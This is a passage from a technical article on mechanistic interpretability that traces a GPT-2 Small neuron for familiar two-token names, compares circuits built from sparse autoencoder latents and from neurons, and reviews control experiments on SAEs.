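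The head lowers the neuron's input on unknown pairs because of those other tokens. According to the revised post, tokens that often begin known phrases have a positive $T$, while most other words, such as articles and prepositions, have a negative one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $T$ is 3 for "Hong" and −1 for each of the four words around it. On "Hong Kong", with 93% of the attention on "Hong", the head contributes 0.93 × 3 − 0.07 × 1 = 2.72. If the next word didn't go with "Hong", the attention would spread evenly across all five words and the contribution would be 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2.

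The neuron can therefore use the spread of attention as a signal of whether two words belong together. In a text made up only of words that often begin phrases, every token would have a positive $T$, so head 0.7 should raise the neuron's input even when no two neighbouring words form a known pair. The researcher proposes this as a way to trick the model, which would be easy to test, but gives no results.

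### From 2.5 billion pairs to a short list

To test this account, the researcher used it to generate pairs of tokens that the model should recognise. GPT-2's vocabulary gives 50,257², or about 2.53 billion, ordered pairs, which the researcher filtered in two steps.

1. For each second token "b", keep the first tokens "a" whose EQKE score is about 4.0 above average. The score must also be higher than the score of "b" with itself, since otherwise the head would attend to "b". About a million pairs remain, or one in 2,500.
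2. Assume that head 0.7 attends only to "a", so that $\alpha = 1$. Calculate $D(b) + T(a)$ for each remaining pair, and keep those above a threshold.

In its first step, the revised filter estimates how much attention "a" would get in a fixed, generic text and requires a minimum share. The whole filter runs in under a second on a T4, a modest graphics card, because it needs only a few large matrix operations.

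The first step alone left too many nonsense pairs to be useful. After the second, the researcher's impression was that "at least 50%" of the pairs were real. The post lists only pairs in which both tokens begin with a space, using a threshold chosen to keep the list short. Of the roughly 190 pairs listed, about 120 are recognisable names or phrases, such as "Hong Kong", "Harry Potter", "Planned Parenthood" and "ice cream". Others are clearly wrong, including "Marshall Kong", "Capitol dioxide" and "Indianapolis Castle".

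A few of the odd pairs are names with the middle missing. "Call Duty", "Ghost Shell" and "Madison Garden" presumably come from *Call of Duty*, *Ghost in the Shell* and Madison Square Garden. Such pairs can appear because EQKE ignores position and head 0.7 can attend to any of the last few tokens. The model may well use the head to connect "Duty" with "Call" across the "of". If so, the circuit recognises parts of some longer names, and the filter is wrong only in listing those parts as adjacent.

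### Why "Marshall Kong" gets through

The researcher attributes many of the errors to the low rank of head 0.7. Rank is the number of independent dimensions in a matrix, and EQKE has a rank of at most 64 because the head represents each token with 64 numbers when it computes a score. The head therefore can't set the scores of all 2.5 billion token pairs independently.

The problem is clearest in a head of rank 1, where each token has a single number and the score for a pair is the product of its two numbers. Suppose the head should link "Hong" to "Kong" and "Marshall" to "Islands". If all four tokens have the value 2, both correct pairs score 4, but so do "Marshall Kong" and "Hong Islands". With rank 2, "Hong" and "Kong" can have the values (2, 0), while "Marshall" and "Islands" have (0, 2). The correct pairs still score 4, and the wrong ones score 0.

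A head of rank 64 could keep 64 groups completely apart in this way. It can link far more pairs if the groups overlap, but then some unrelated words will get high scores too, much like interference between features in superposition.

The neuron can't correct these mistakes. Once the head attends fully to "a", the neuron's input is $D(b) + T(a)$, where each term depends on only one token. This sum can be low enough to rule out a pair whose first word rarely begins a phrase or whose second word rarely ends one. But if "Marshall" and "Kong" are both common in known pairs, the sum will be high whether or not they belong together. All the information about which words go together has to come from the head's attention.

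The printed list fits this explanation. Nine of its pairs begin with "Serge", including "Serge Johnson", "Serge Roberts" and "Serge balls", as one would expect if "Serge" had an unusually large $T$. The researcher also noticed that a famous surname tends to appear with about five first names, only some of which are right.

Training does little to discourage these errors in GPT-2. "Marshall Kong" almost never appears in ordinary text, so a false alarm on it adds almost nothing to the training loss. The researcher notes that later layers may also correct the mistake, but doesn't investigate this.

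### How much the list proves

Even if half the list were wrong, it would be strong evidence that the circuit contains information about familiar pairs. If GPT-2 recognised a million pairs, only about 0.04% of randomly chosen pairs would be among them. The researcher chose the neuron using a handful of phrases, so that choice can't explain the long list of other phrases the neuron helped to recover.

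Another advantage is that the names come from the weights, not a collection of text, so they can't reflect one collection's quirks, as the top passages for BERT did. The researcher describes this as partly recovering the training data and considers it a good way to check an explanation of a circuit.

It is much less clear how complete the circuit is. The researcher didn't measure the filter's recall, but it may be low. None of the five known phrases used to find the neuron appears on the revised list in exactly the same form, although "social Security" does. The researcher set strict thresholds to keep the list short, so looser ones might recover all five. But the revised list is already noisier than the original, and looser thresholds would probably add more pairs like "Snake Village" and "Magic Tesla".

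The 50% figure for real pairs is also only an impression. Nobody graded a random sample against an outside source, and there are no control lists. A useful control would keep the first step but replace neuron 2946 with other first-layer neurons in the second. If many of them produced a similar list, the result would be mostly due to head 0.7.

A separate LessWrong project, *Verified knowledge extraction from language models*, shows why such controls are useful. It searched a model for facts about 62,000 subjects and obtained 696. The same procedure gave 32 with the wrong subject and one with a random direction. The researchers could check only 107 of 400 sampled facts against outside sources, and 90.7% of those 107 were correct. Grading GPT-2's pairs should be easier, because one can count how often each pair occurs in a large body of text.

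A more basic check is to run GPT-2 on the listed pairs and record neuron 2946's actual activation. If the neuron is active on "Marshall Kong", the mistake is in the model. Otherwise, the error comes from the filter's simplifications, perhaps because head 0.7 doesn't attend fully to "Marshall" in a real sentence.

Gibson's paper made this kind of comparison for other first-layer neurons, which respond to the general kind of text, such as astronomy or computer code. For these neurons, the contribution predicted from the weights and a single sample text had a median correlation of 0.95 with the real contribution across 1,000 texts, and left about 14% of the variation unexplained. The approximation was worse on the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of common words like "the" and "of". Those predictions were for heads that average over many tokens, so errors tend to cancel out. Head 0.7 depends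 on one or two tokens, so predictions for it may be less accurate.

### Whether a probe would do

A commenter on the post liked that the approach needed no dataset, but suggested a probe could presumably have found the "known entity" direction just as well. The commenter also asked what method one would use without studying the circuit. One possibility was to pick a random first token, let the model predict the second, and keep the pairs to which the model assigns the highest probability.

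The researcher agreed that a probe would work, since one could find a direction for recognition and then run the model on all 2.5 billion pairs. But the researcher saw two practical advantages in the circuit. It avoids most of the computation of running the model, and it shows in advance that two tokens are enough for most of the signal. The researcher did not go as far as claiming that only interpretability could do this. The revised post adds that the filter still has to calculate a score for every pair, so it reduces computation by a constant factor and doesn't scale any better.

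Using attention scores might scale better to longer names than running every sequence through the model. There are about 127 trillion possible three-token sequences, far too many to run. Attention scores compare only two tokens at a time, so the researcher hopes to search a circuit for three-token names pair by pair. The researcher has not yet found such a circuit, and head 0.7's errors on pairs might multiply in longer sequences.

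The researcher also defended the role of the SAE. The idea of looking for a few neurons came from sparse probing, but the researcher looked for this property because SAEs had already revealed a recognition feature that no one had specified in advance. That result also made it reasonable to expect a neuron chosen on a few examples to work on others.

This gives the SAE a little too much credit, because Ferrando and colleagues were already looking for entity recognition, and Gottesman and Geva's earlier probes could have led to the same search in GPT-2. The neuron is still a good example of how little compute it can take to follow up an SAE finding in a different model. Training SAEs for GPT-2 Small would have taken far more than looking for the neuron did.

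### Does the neuron match the feature?

The neuron and the published latents differ in several ways:

| | Entity latents | Neuron 2946 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 Small |
| Position in the model | Layers 13 and 15 of 26 | First of 12 layers |
| Meaning of "known" | The model recalls at least two facts | The pair is familiar to the researcher |
| Length of name | Any | Two tokens in the proposed circuit |
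| Labelled examples | Tens of thousands | Ten or fewer |

The most important difference is depth. The first layer can combine "Hong" with "Kong", but the model has done little computation by then that could retrieve anything about the place. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that a small number of directions in the early layers of five models was enough to represent which entity a name refers to. But a model could represent this without representing whether it knows any facts about the entity.

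Neuron 2946 could be an early step towards recognizing known entities. Treating "Hong Kong" as a unit before looking up facts about it would help a model, and a later feature for known entities could combine many such signals. The researcher suggests instead that the neuron helps the model handle superposition. If GPT-2 stores many pairs as overlapping directions, an unknown pair may weakly activate several of them. Later layers could filter out this interference whenever the recognition neuron is inactive. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has been tested.

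Several experiments would show how closely the neuron and the feature correspond.

The most direct test would be to repeat Ferrando and colleagues' search on GPT-2 Small and its SAEs, then measure how well neuron 2946 separates the same names. The known and unknown names should be equally common and equally predictable, so that familiar wording alone can't produce a high score. GPT-2 Small knows few facts, which may make it hard to collect enough known names.

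One existing SAE latent to compare with the neuron comes from the residual stream just before the seventh block of GPT-2 Small. Its automatic label on Neuronpedia describes it as probably "a form of named entity recognition". This suggests that it responds to names in general, so the first step would be to check whether it distinguishes known names from invented ones. If it does, ablating neuron 2946 on known pairs and measuring the change in the latent's activation would show whether the neuron's signal feeds into the latent.

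Ablation should also include the other neurons that the researcher noticed but didn't name, because they may have the same effect. Opposing neurons can also complicate the result. In the companion post on attention heads, two first-layer neurons, 300 and 704, both respond to British text but write in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel each other out. Removing one of such a pair could have a larger effect than removing both.

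One could test the circuit by editing only head 0.7's attention and leaving the words unchanged. For "Hong Kong", spreading the attention evenly should switch the neuron off. For a made-up pair, concentrating it on the first word should often switch the neuron on.

Nobody appears to have run any of these tests on neuron 2946 since. Gibson's October 2025 paper continues the work on GPT-2 Small's first layer, but its main results are about the six heads that attend widely and the neurons that depend on them.

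## Causal tests: circuits built from latents and from neurons

Researchers have run larger interventions of this kind on other behaviours. They look for a small set of units that can reproduce a behaviour when they ablate the rest of the model, once using latents and once using neurons. They can then compare how many latents and how many neurons were needed, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the passages that activate a unit most.

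The first comparisons between circuits built from latents and circuits built from neurons favoured latents by a wide margin. In 2026, a study of Llama 3.1 8B closed the gap by changing which values it counted as neurons and how it ranked them.

### Measuring a circuit

Suppose a model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". Let $m$ be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Researchers test a circuit $C$ by ablating every unit outside it and measuring $m$ again.

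These causal tests usually use mean ablation, which sets a unit to its average over the dataset. If a neuron's activation is 3 after plural subjects and 1 after singular ones, and the two are equally common, its average is 2. Setting the neuron to 2 still signals to later layers that there is a noun, but not whether it is plural. Setting it to zero would give it a value it never takes on these sentences, which might affect later layers unpredictably.

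Two scores summarise the result. Let $M$ be the full model, $\emptyset$ the model with every unit ablated, and $M \setminus C$ the model with only the circuit ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

Suppose $m$ averages 4.0 in the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated. The circuit alone gives 3.65, and the rest of the model without the circuit gives 1.2. Faithfulness is then 3.15/3.5 = 0.9, and completeness is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. The name "completeness" is confusing because the ideal score is 0, meaning the model can't do the task without the circuit.

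A circuit can score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness. If two neurons carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, a circuit containing just one can have a faithfulness of 1. Ablating that neuron changes nothing, because the other still supplies the information, so completeness is also 1, which is a bad score on that measure.

### Ranking the units

Researchers choose a circuit by scoring how much each unit matters. The most direct method is activation patching, which Miller and Neo used to find the "an" neuron. It replaces one unit's activation $a$ on a prompt $x$ with that unit's value $a'$ from a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with "secretary", and measures the change in $m$. But each unit requires a separate run, and Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token.

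Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of $m$:

$$m(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - m(x) \;\approx\; (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but its estimate can be wrong because it uses the slope at a single point. Suppose $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2)$, and patching moves $a$ from 1 to 5. The true effect is 3, but the slope at $a = 1$ is zero, so attribution patching estimates zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope from $a = 1$ to $a = 5$. The slope is 0 for the first quarter and 1 for the rest, so the estimate is 4 × 0.75 = 3, which is correct. This method needs several backward passes, usually about ten.

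### Agreement circuits in Pythia and Gemma

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used integrated gradients to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The sentence openings they tested ranged from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers". They used SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, then repeated the search with neurons in place of latents.

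| Model | Latents that explain most of the behaviour | Neurons needed to explain half |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The completeness results were similar. Ablating a few latents destroyed the models' performance, while doing the same with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. All these scores exclude the first third of each circuit, because early units respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from the sentences that produced the circuit.

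The latent circuits also had a readable structure. In both models, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb form. When a clause separates the subject from the verb, other latents detect the clause's boundaries and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. But to get circuits small enough to label by hand (86 units in Pythia and 223 in Gemma), the researchers had to accept a faithfulness of only 0.21 for each.

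### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether readable units are useful in practice. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. As in SAEBench's bias-removal test, profession was correlated with gender in the training data, where every professor was a man and every nurse a woman.

Their method, SHIFT, finds the classifier's circuit, has a person read each latent in it, and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the job. In Pythia, the person rejected 55 of 67 latents, and in Gemma 43 of 46. The researchers then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives overall accuracy, followed by accuracy on whichever of the four groups did worst:

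| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9%, 24.4% | 67.7%, 18.2% |
| Latents ablated by hand (SHIFT) | 88.5%, 76.0% | 76.0%, 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1%, 89.0% | 95.0%, 92.9% |
| Neurons ablated using gender labels | 75.5%, 41.5% | 65.1%, 5.6% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0%, 91.9% | 95.0%, 93.1% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using that data. The researchers gave up on a version that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. For the fourth row, they used labelled, balanced data to pick the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and the result was still much worse. Those neurons also helped to identify the profession.

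The neuron comparison uses equal numbers of neurons and latents, which puts neurons at a disadvantage because one latent can represent a direction spread across hundreds of coordinates. The neuron results should also be compared with SHIFT without retraining. Another method that needs no SAE, a probe on the text's similarity to a list of concepts, reached 86.7% on the worst group in Gemma, well above SHIFT's 50.0% before retraining. The post *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias bias in bios* mainly criticizes the dataset. If gender shows up mostly in single words, such as pronouns, removing it is an easy test.

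### Years in GPT-2 Small

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder latents with neurons in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model is given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" and has to predict a two-digit number above 37. Earlier work by Michael Hanna and colleagues had traced much of this ability to the eleventh MLP layer.

The researchers ran 100 such prompts, one for each possible pair of digits. They ranked the layer's latents and neurons by how much their activations varied across the prompts, kept the top $k$ of each kind, and set the rest to zero. They measured performance as the total probability of the years after the starting year minus the total probability of the other years.

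With fewer than 24 units, circuits built from latents did better than circuits built from neurons. A handful of latents recovered most of the original performance, and matching them took many more neurons. Adding the 24th latent sharply reduced performance, possibly because it promotes all the two-digit years about equally. The researchers also plotted the results without this latent. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

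The neurons here are true MLP neurons, so this is the most direct evidence for GPT-2 Small, but the test favours latents in two ways. First, most latents are already zero on any given token, whereas GPT-2's neurons rarely are, so setting thousands of neurons to zero also removes their average contribution. Second, variance is a crude way to rank units by usefulness. The bad latent shows that a unit can vary a lot without helping, and the same may be true of many of the top neurons.

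Transcoders also let researchers trace connections from the weights. If latent $i$ in an early layer has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and a later latent has encoder direction $e_k$, the direct contribution of the first to the second is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_k)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues followed such products back through the model and worked out that one latent responds to semicolons in citations like "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)" before they had read any passage that activates it. This method doesn't work with an SAE on a layer's output, because the layer's nonlinearity lies between its latents and earlier ones. Neurons can be traced in the same way, using the product of one neuron's output weights and a later neuron's input weights, $w_{out}^j \cdot w_{in}^k$, so the case for transcoders over neurons depends on whether their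 latents are easier to interpret.

### Hidden activations instead of outputs

*Sparse Feature Circuits* uses "neuron" for any coordinate of a vector inside the model, even if no nonlinearity comes before it. The baseline in the agreement tests therefore consisted of coordinates of the residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs. Unlike the hidden activations of an MLP layer, these coordinates are not a privileged basis.

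Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B using the hidden activations. For each of the four kinds of sentence, they used 300 pairs to find the circuits and 40 new pairs to test them. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores, even though each layer has more hidden neurons to search (14,336) than output coordinates (4,096).

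In Gemma 2 2B, the same change again made circuits about 100 times smaller. Marks and colleagues had found a gap of the same size between latents and "neurons" in that model, so the choice of baseline could account for nearly all of that gap.

SAE latents in Llama still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with a better way to rank the units.

### How RelP scores a neuron

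The method is relevance patching, or RelP, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe for several kinds of transformer. For neurons in Llama, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original and counterfactual prompts and record each neuron's two activations, $a$ and $a'$.
2. Hold fixed the parts that make the model nonlinear, at the values they take on the original prompt. These are the attention weights, the number that each normalisation step divides by, and the factor $\sigma(g)$ in Llama's activation function, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$.
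3. Wherever the model multiplies two readings of its input together, halve the gradient.
4. Run one backward pass from $m$. This gives every neuron a coefficient $\rho$, and its score is $(a - a')\rho$.
5. Keep the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and test them in the original model, with nothing held fixed.

Normalisation is an example of why step 2 helps. Suppose it divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the vector would leave the result unchanged, so the ordinary gradient implies that the vector as a whole contributes nothing. With the 5 held fixed, the coordinates contribute 0.6 and 0.8, which match the actual output.

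Step 3 prevents double counting. If a neuron's two readings are 3 and 2, their product is 6. The slope of the product with respect to the first reading is 2, so the first reading gets credit for 3 × 2 = 6. The second also gets 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient gives each reading 3, so the total equals the product.

RelP isn't exact. In the ReLU example above, the fixed factor would be zero on the original prompt, so RelP would miss the effect, as attribution patching does. The evidence for RelP is experimental. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared each method's estimates with the results of real activation patching, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with those results was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

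With RelP, about 200 neurons in Llama were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This total counts a neuron separately at each token, so a five-token sentence has more than two million candidates. RelP also slightly improved the results for latents from SAEs on the MLP outputs, but not for latents from SAEs on the residual stream. Neurons still did better than the other sets of coordinates when the researchers ranked units without counterfactual prompts.

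The ranking method alone couldn't have closed the gap. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied RelP to the Pythia-70M circuits with the older kind of "neuron", they still needed about 1,500 of them to explain half of the behaviour, whereas about 100 latents explained most of it.

Better selection may help latents too. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes training a mask that keeps or drops each latent, and this method found smaller circuits than integrated gradients did. Arora and colleagues' result therefore shows that neurons match latents when both are ranked by the same methods, but it does not show which would do better if both were selected with the best available search.

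### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also tried a two-step task. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The Anthropic researchers who traced the refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku had already studied this task with a cross-layer transcoder.

In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues selected every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. They excluded 12 of these by hand, which left 257. After reading automatically generated descriptions of the remaining neurons, they picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). The groups match those from the earlier study, which used a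 different model and a different kind of unit.

They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 to see whether the answer changed as expected. It did for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

The clearest result concerns neuron 8079 in layer 23, which belongs to the "say a capital" group and is described as the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled this single neuron by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of the same kind. For most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore affects the second step of the reasoning across many states. Arora and colleagues found it without training an SAE or transcoder.

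The group labels are less precise than they sound. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron to words ending in "un". The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and set a separate steering strength for each group. The experiment shows that some neurons in the circuit have roughly the expected roles, but it provides little evidence about the other 234.

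### What an SAE leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, so a circuit of latents may leave out something that matters, a problem that a circuit of neurons avoids. In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues put the reconstruction error at 1% to 15% of the variance for their Pythia SAEs.

They handled the error at each site and token by treating it as an extra unit, which the circuit can include or leave out. But an error unit in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers that nobody can interpret, so counting it as one unit makes latent circuits look smaller than they are. Performance collapsed when the error units for the residual stream were removed. Removing only those for the attention and MLP layers lowered it less. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* describes the same collapse in an agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B.

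Arora and colleagues also let the latent circuits include error units, which, if anything, favors SAEs in the comparison. Neuron circuits don't need error units, because the neurons together account for everything the MLP layers compute.

The trade-off is less one-sided in whole-model graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built these graphs from the most active neurons and from transcoder latents, and measured how much of the influence on the output passes through the chosen units instead of through error terms. With 10 to 100 units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons, but TopK transcoders didn't. Neurons have the advantage of no error only when all of them are kept, because dropping the less active ones introduces error.

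### How much is left to read

Two hundred neurons are far fewer than two million, but still a lot for a person to understand, and a circuit can have many more connections than neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons in the agreement task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better descriptions of the neurons and a principled way to group them.

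Their agreement circuit shows how much the descriptions matter. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 had the automatic label "words indicating qualities or categories", which suggests no connection to the task. When the researchers read the passages that activated it most, they found it responds to plural nouns in several languages.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, still take the older view that polysemantic neurons make circuits dense and hard to read. They also point out that most circuit-finding methods need an extremely large amount of computation because there are so many latents. The agreement tests don't settle whether a circuit is readable, since each unit in a small circuit can do several other things on other text. Latent circuits have a similar problem with size. The 86-unit circuit, for example, has a faithfulness of 0.21.

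### Whether this carries over to GPT-2 Small

In the gated MLP layers of Llama and Gemma, the two readings that each neuron multiplies are $u$ and $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$, or a similar function of $g$. When $g$ is large and positive, the neuron's activation is close to the product $gu$, which one can rewrite as

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big]$$

The activation is therefore strongly positive for inputs along one direction and strongly negative for inputs along another. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two sides as separate features. In Arora and colleagues' circuit, the negative side of one neuron responds to plural subjects in English, and its positive side seems to respond, less cleanly, to forms of Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "to be able to".

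A neuron in GPT-2 Small has only one input direction, and GELU never takes its activation below about −0.17, so only its positive activations are useful. The model also has only about a twelfth as many neurons as Llama, so its features may have to share neurons more. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may be part of the reason their circuits are so small.

However, the main reason for choosing hidden activations applies equally to GPT-2, because GELU also acts on each neuron separately. RelP has rules for GELU and for GPT-2's form of normalisation, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that its results agree well with those of activation patching in GPT-2 Small, though only for whole layers. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) searches all 36,864 neurons of a model with GPT-2 Small's dimensions, but that model was trained separately to have sparse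 weights.

The year task is therefore the closest evidence for the original GPT-2 Small, and on that task a few latents did better than a few neurons. Repeating it with mean ablation and RelP scores would show how much of the difference came from the testing method. The same method could rank neuron 2946 against the model's other neurons on prompts about familiar names, which would show whether the model's predictions depend on it.

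## Control experiments: chance, repeat training and matching neurons

Ablation can show that a latent affects a model's output, but the latent may still reflect the SAE's training more than the model. To test for this, researchers have fitted SAEs to untrained models, fixed parts of an SAE at random values, made artificial data with known features, and repeated SAE training from a different random start. They have also checked how many latents are close copies of single neurons.

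### SAEs on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embedding table, and others had random embeddings too. As another control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding for each token every time it occurred, so the input contained no information about the text.

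Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and then performed the fuzzing test. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with meaningless input scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained version.

Random weights can give readable latents because a random network still passes on its input. If a vector is a sum of feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

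$$W\Big(\sum_i z_i f_i\Big) = \sum_i z_i\,(W f_i)$$

Random linear layers change the directions of features, but not which features are active or by how much. Each word starts with its own vector, so an SAE can find a latent for "papers" or "trainers" even if the model has learned nothing. Nonlinear layers complicate this, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, a random MLP mostly preserved the sparse structure of its input and sometimes made it sparser.

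The latents of trained and random models do differ in kind. One latent from a fully random model responds to "Christian" both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in "Christian leaders". To measure how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens, the researchers calculated its entropy, $-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$, where $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some latents were both readable and active on many different tokens. In random models, entropy tended to stay lower, and the readable latents were mostly those for single tokens.

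This is the best defense of SAEs, and Heap and colleagues make it themselves. They claim only that a high average readability score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. Bricken and colleagues' scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Neurons need the same control. In Ye and colleagues' readability test, neurons in an untrained Gemma 2 2B scored 0.679, not far below the 0.710 for the trained model.

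### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another they let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. In a third they fixed the encoder directions, which largely determine what activates each latent. The table gives the results for one SAE design, averaged over three runs:

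| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that the random baselines match trained SAEs, but they use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. Across several layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. The results therefore show that these tests separate good SAEs from poor ones less well than people assumed. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests rather than SAEs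 in general.

Keeping the decoder near its random start gave a readability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training, but this baseline still lets latents learn features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be $0.8r + 0.6f$, where $f$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to $r$, so a latent can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature it learns. The encoder was also free to learn, and readability depends only on what activates a latent. When the researchers fixed the encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

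The editing result is harder to explain. With a stricter limit of 0.95, at most about 0.31 of a latent's length can point towards a chosen feature, yet the editing score was 0.681. The test involves learning which of the many latents to change, so it can probably combine many poor directions into a good edit.

### Data with known features

On artificial data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

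When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were far more common than others, as in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all from among the most common. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction did not show that an SAE had found the features.

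The feature directions in these data are unusually close together. By a rough calculation, the cosine between a typical feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.36. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where that cosine is about 0.15, and about 34 features are active at a time. Its data are also more like language, in that some features tend to occur together. In addition, 10,880 of the features belong to hierarchies in which a more specific feature can occur only with its parent, the situation that causes absorption.

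They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, since real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has features. None of the five designs they tested was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the data using only their first few latents, matched the true features best but reconstructed the data relatively poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, exploited the overlap between features to reconstruct the data well without learning the true features.

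Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails on such data is unlikely to work on a real model, because the features in that data are known to be directions. But success on the data would not show that a language model's features are directions too.

### Training the same SAE twice

If an SAE finds a model's features, a second SAE trained on the same data from a different random start should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the latents were shared between runs.

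The rest aren't necessarily artefacts. Suppose a model has a million equally useful features and each SAE learns a random 100,000 of them. Two runs would then share only 10,000 features on average, or 10%, even though every latent was real. In general, two runs that each learn a random $n$ of $N$ features share $n^2/N$ on average, so making the SAEs ten times wider should give a hundred times as many shared latents. The results below don't support this prediction.

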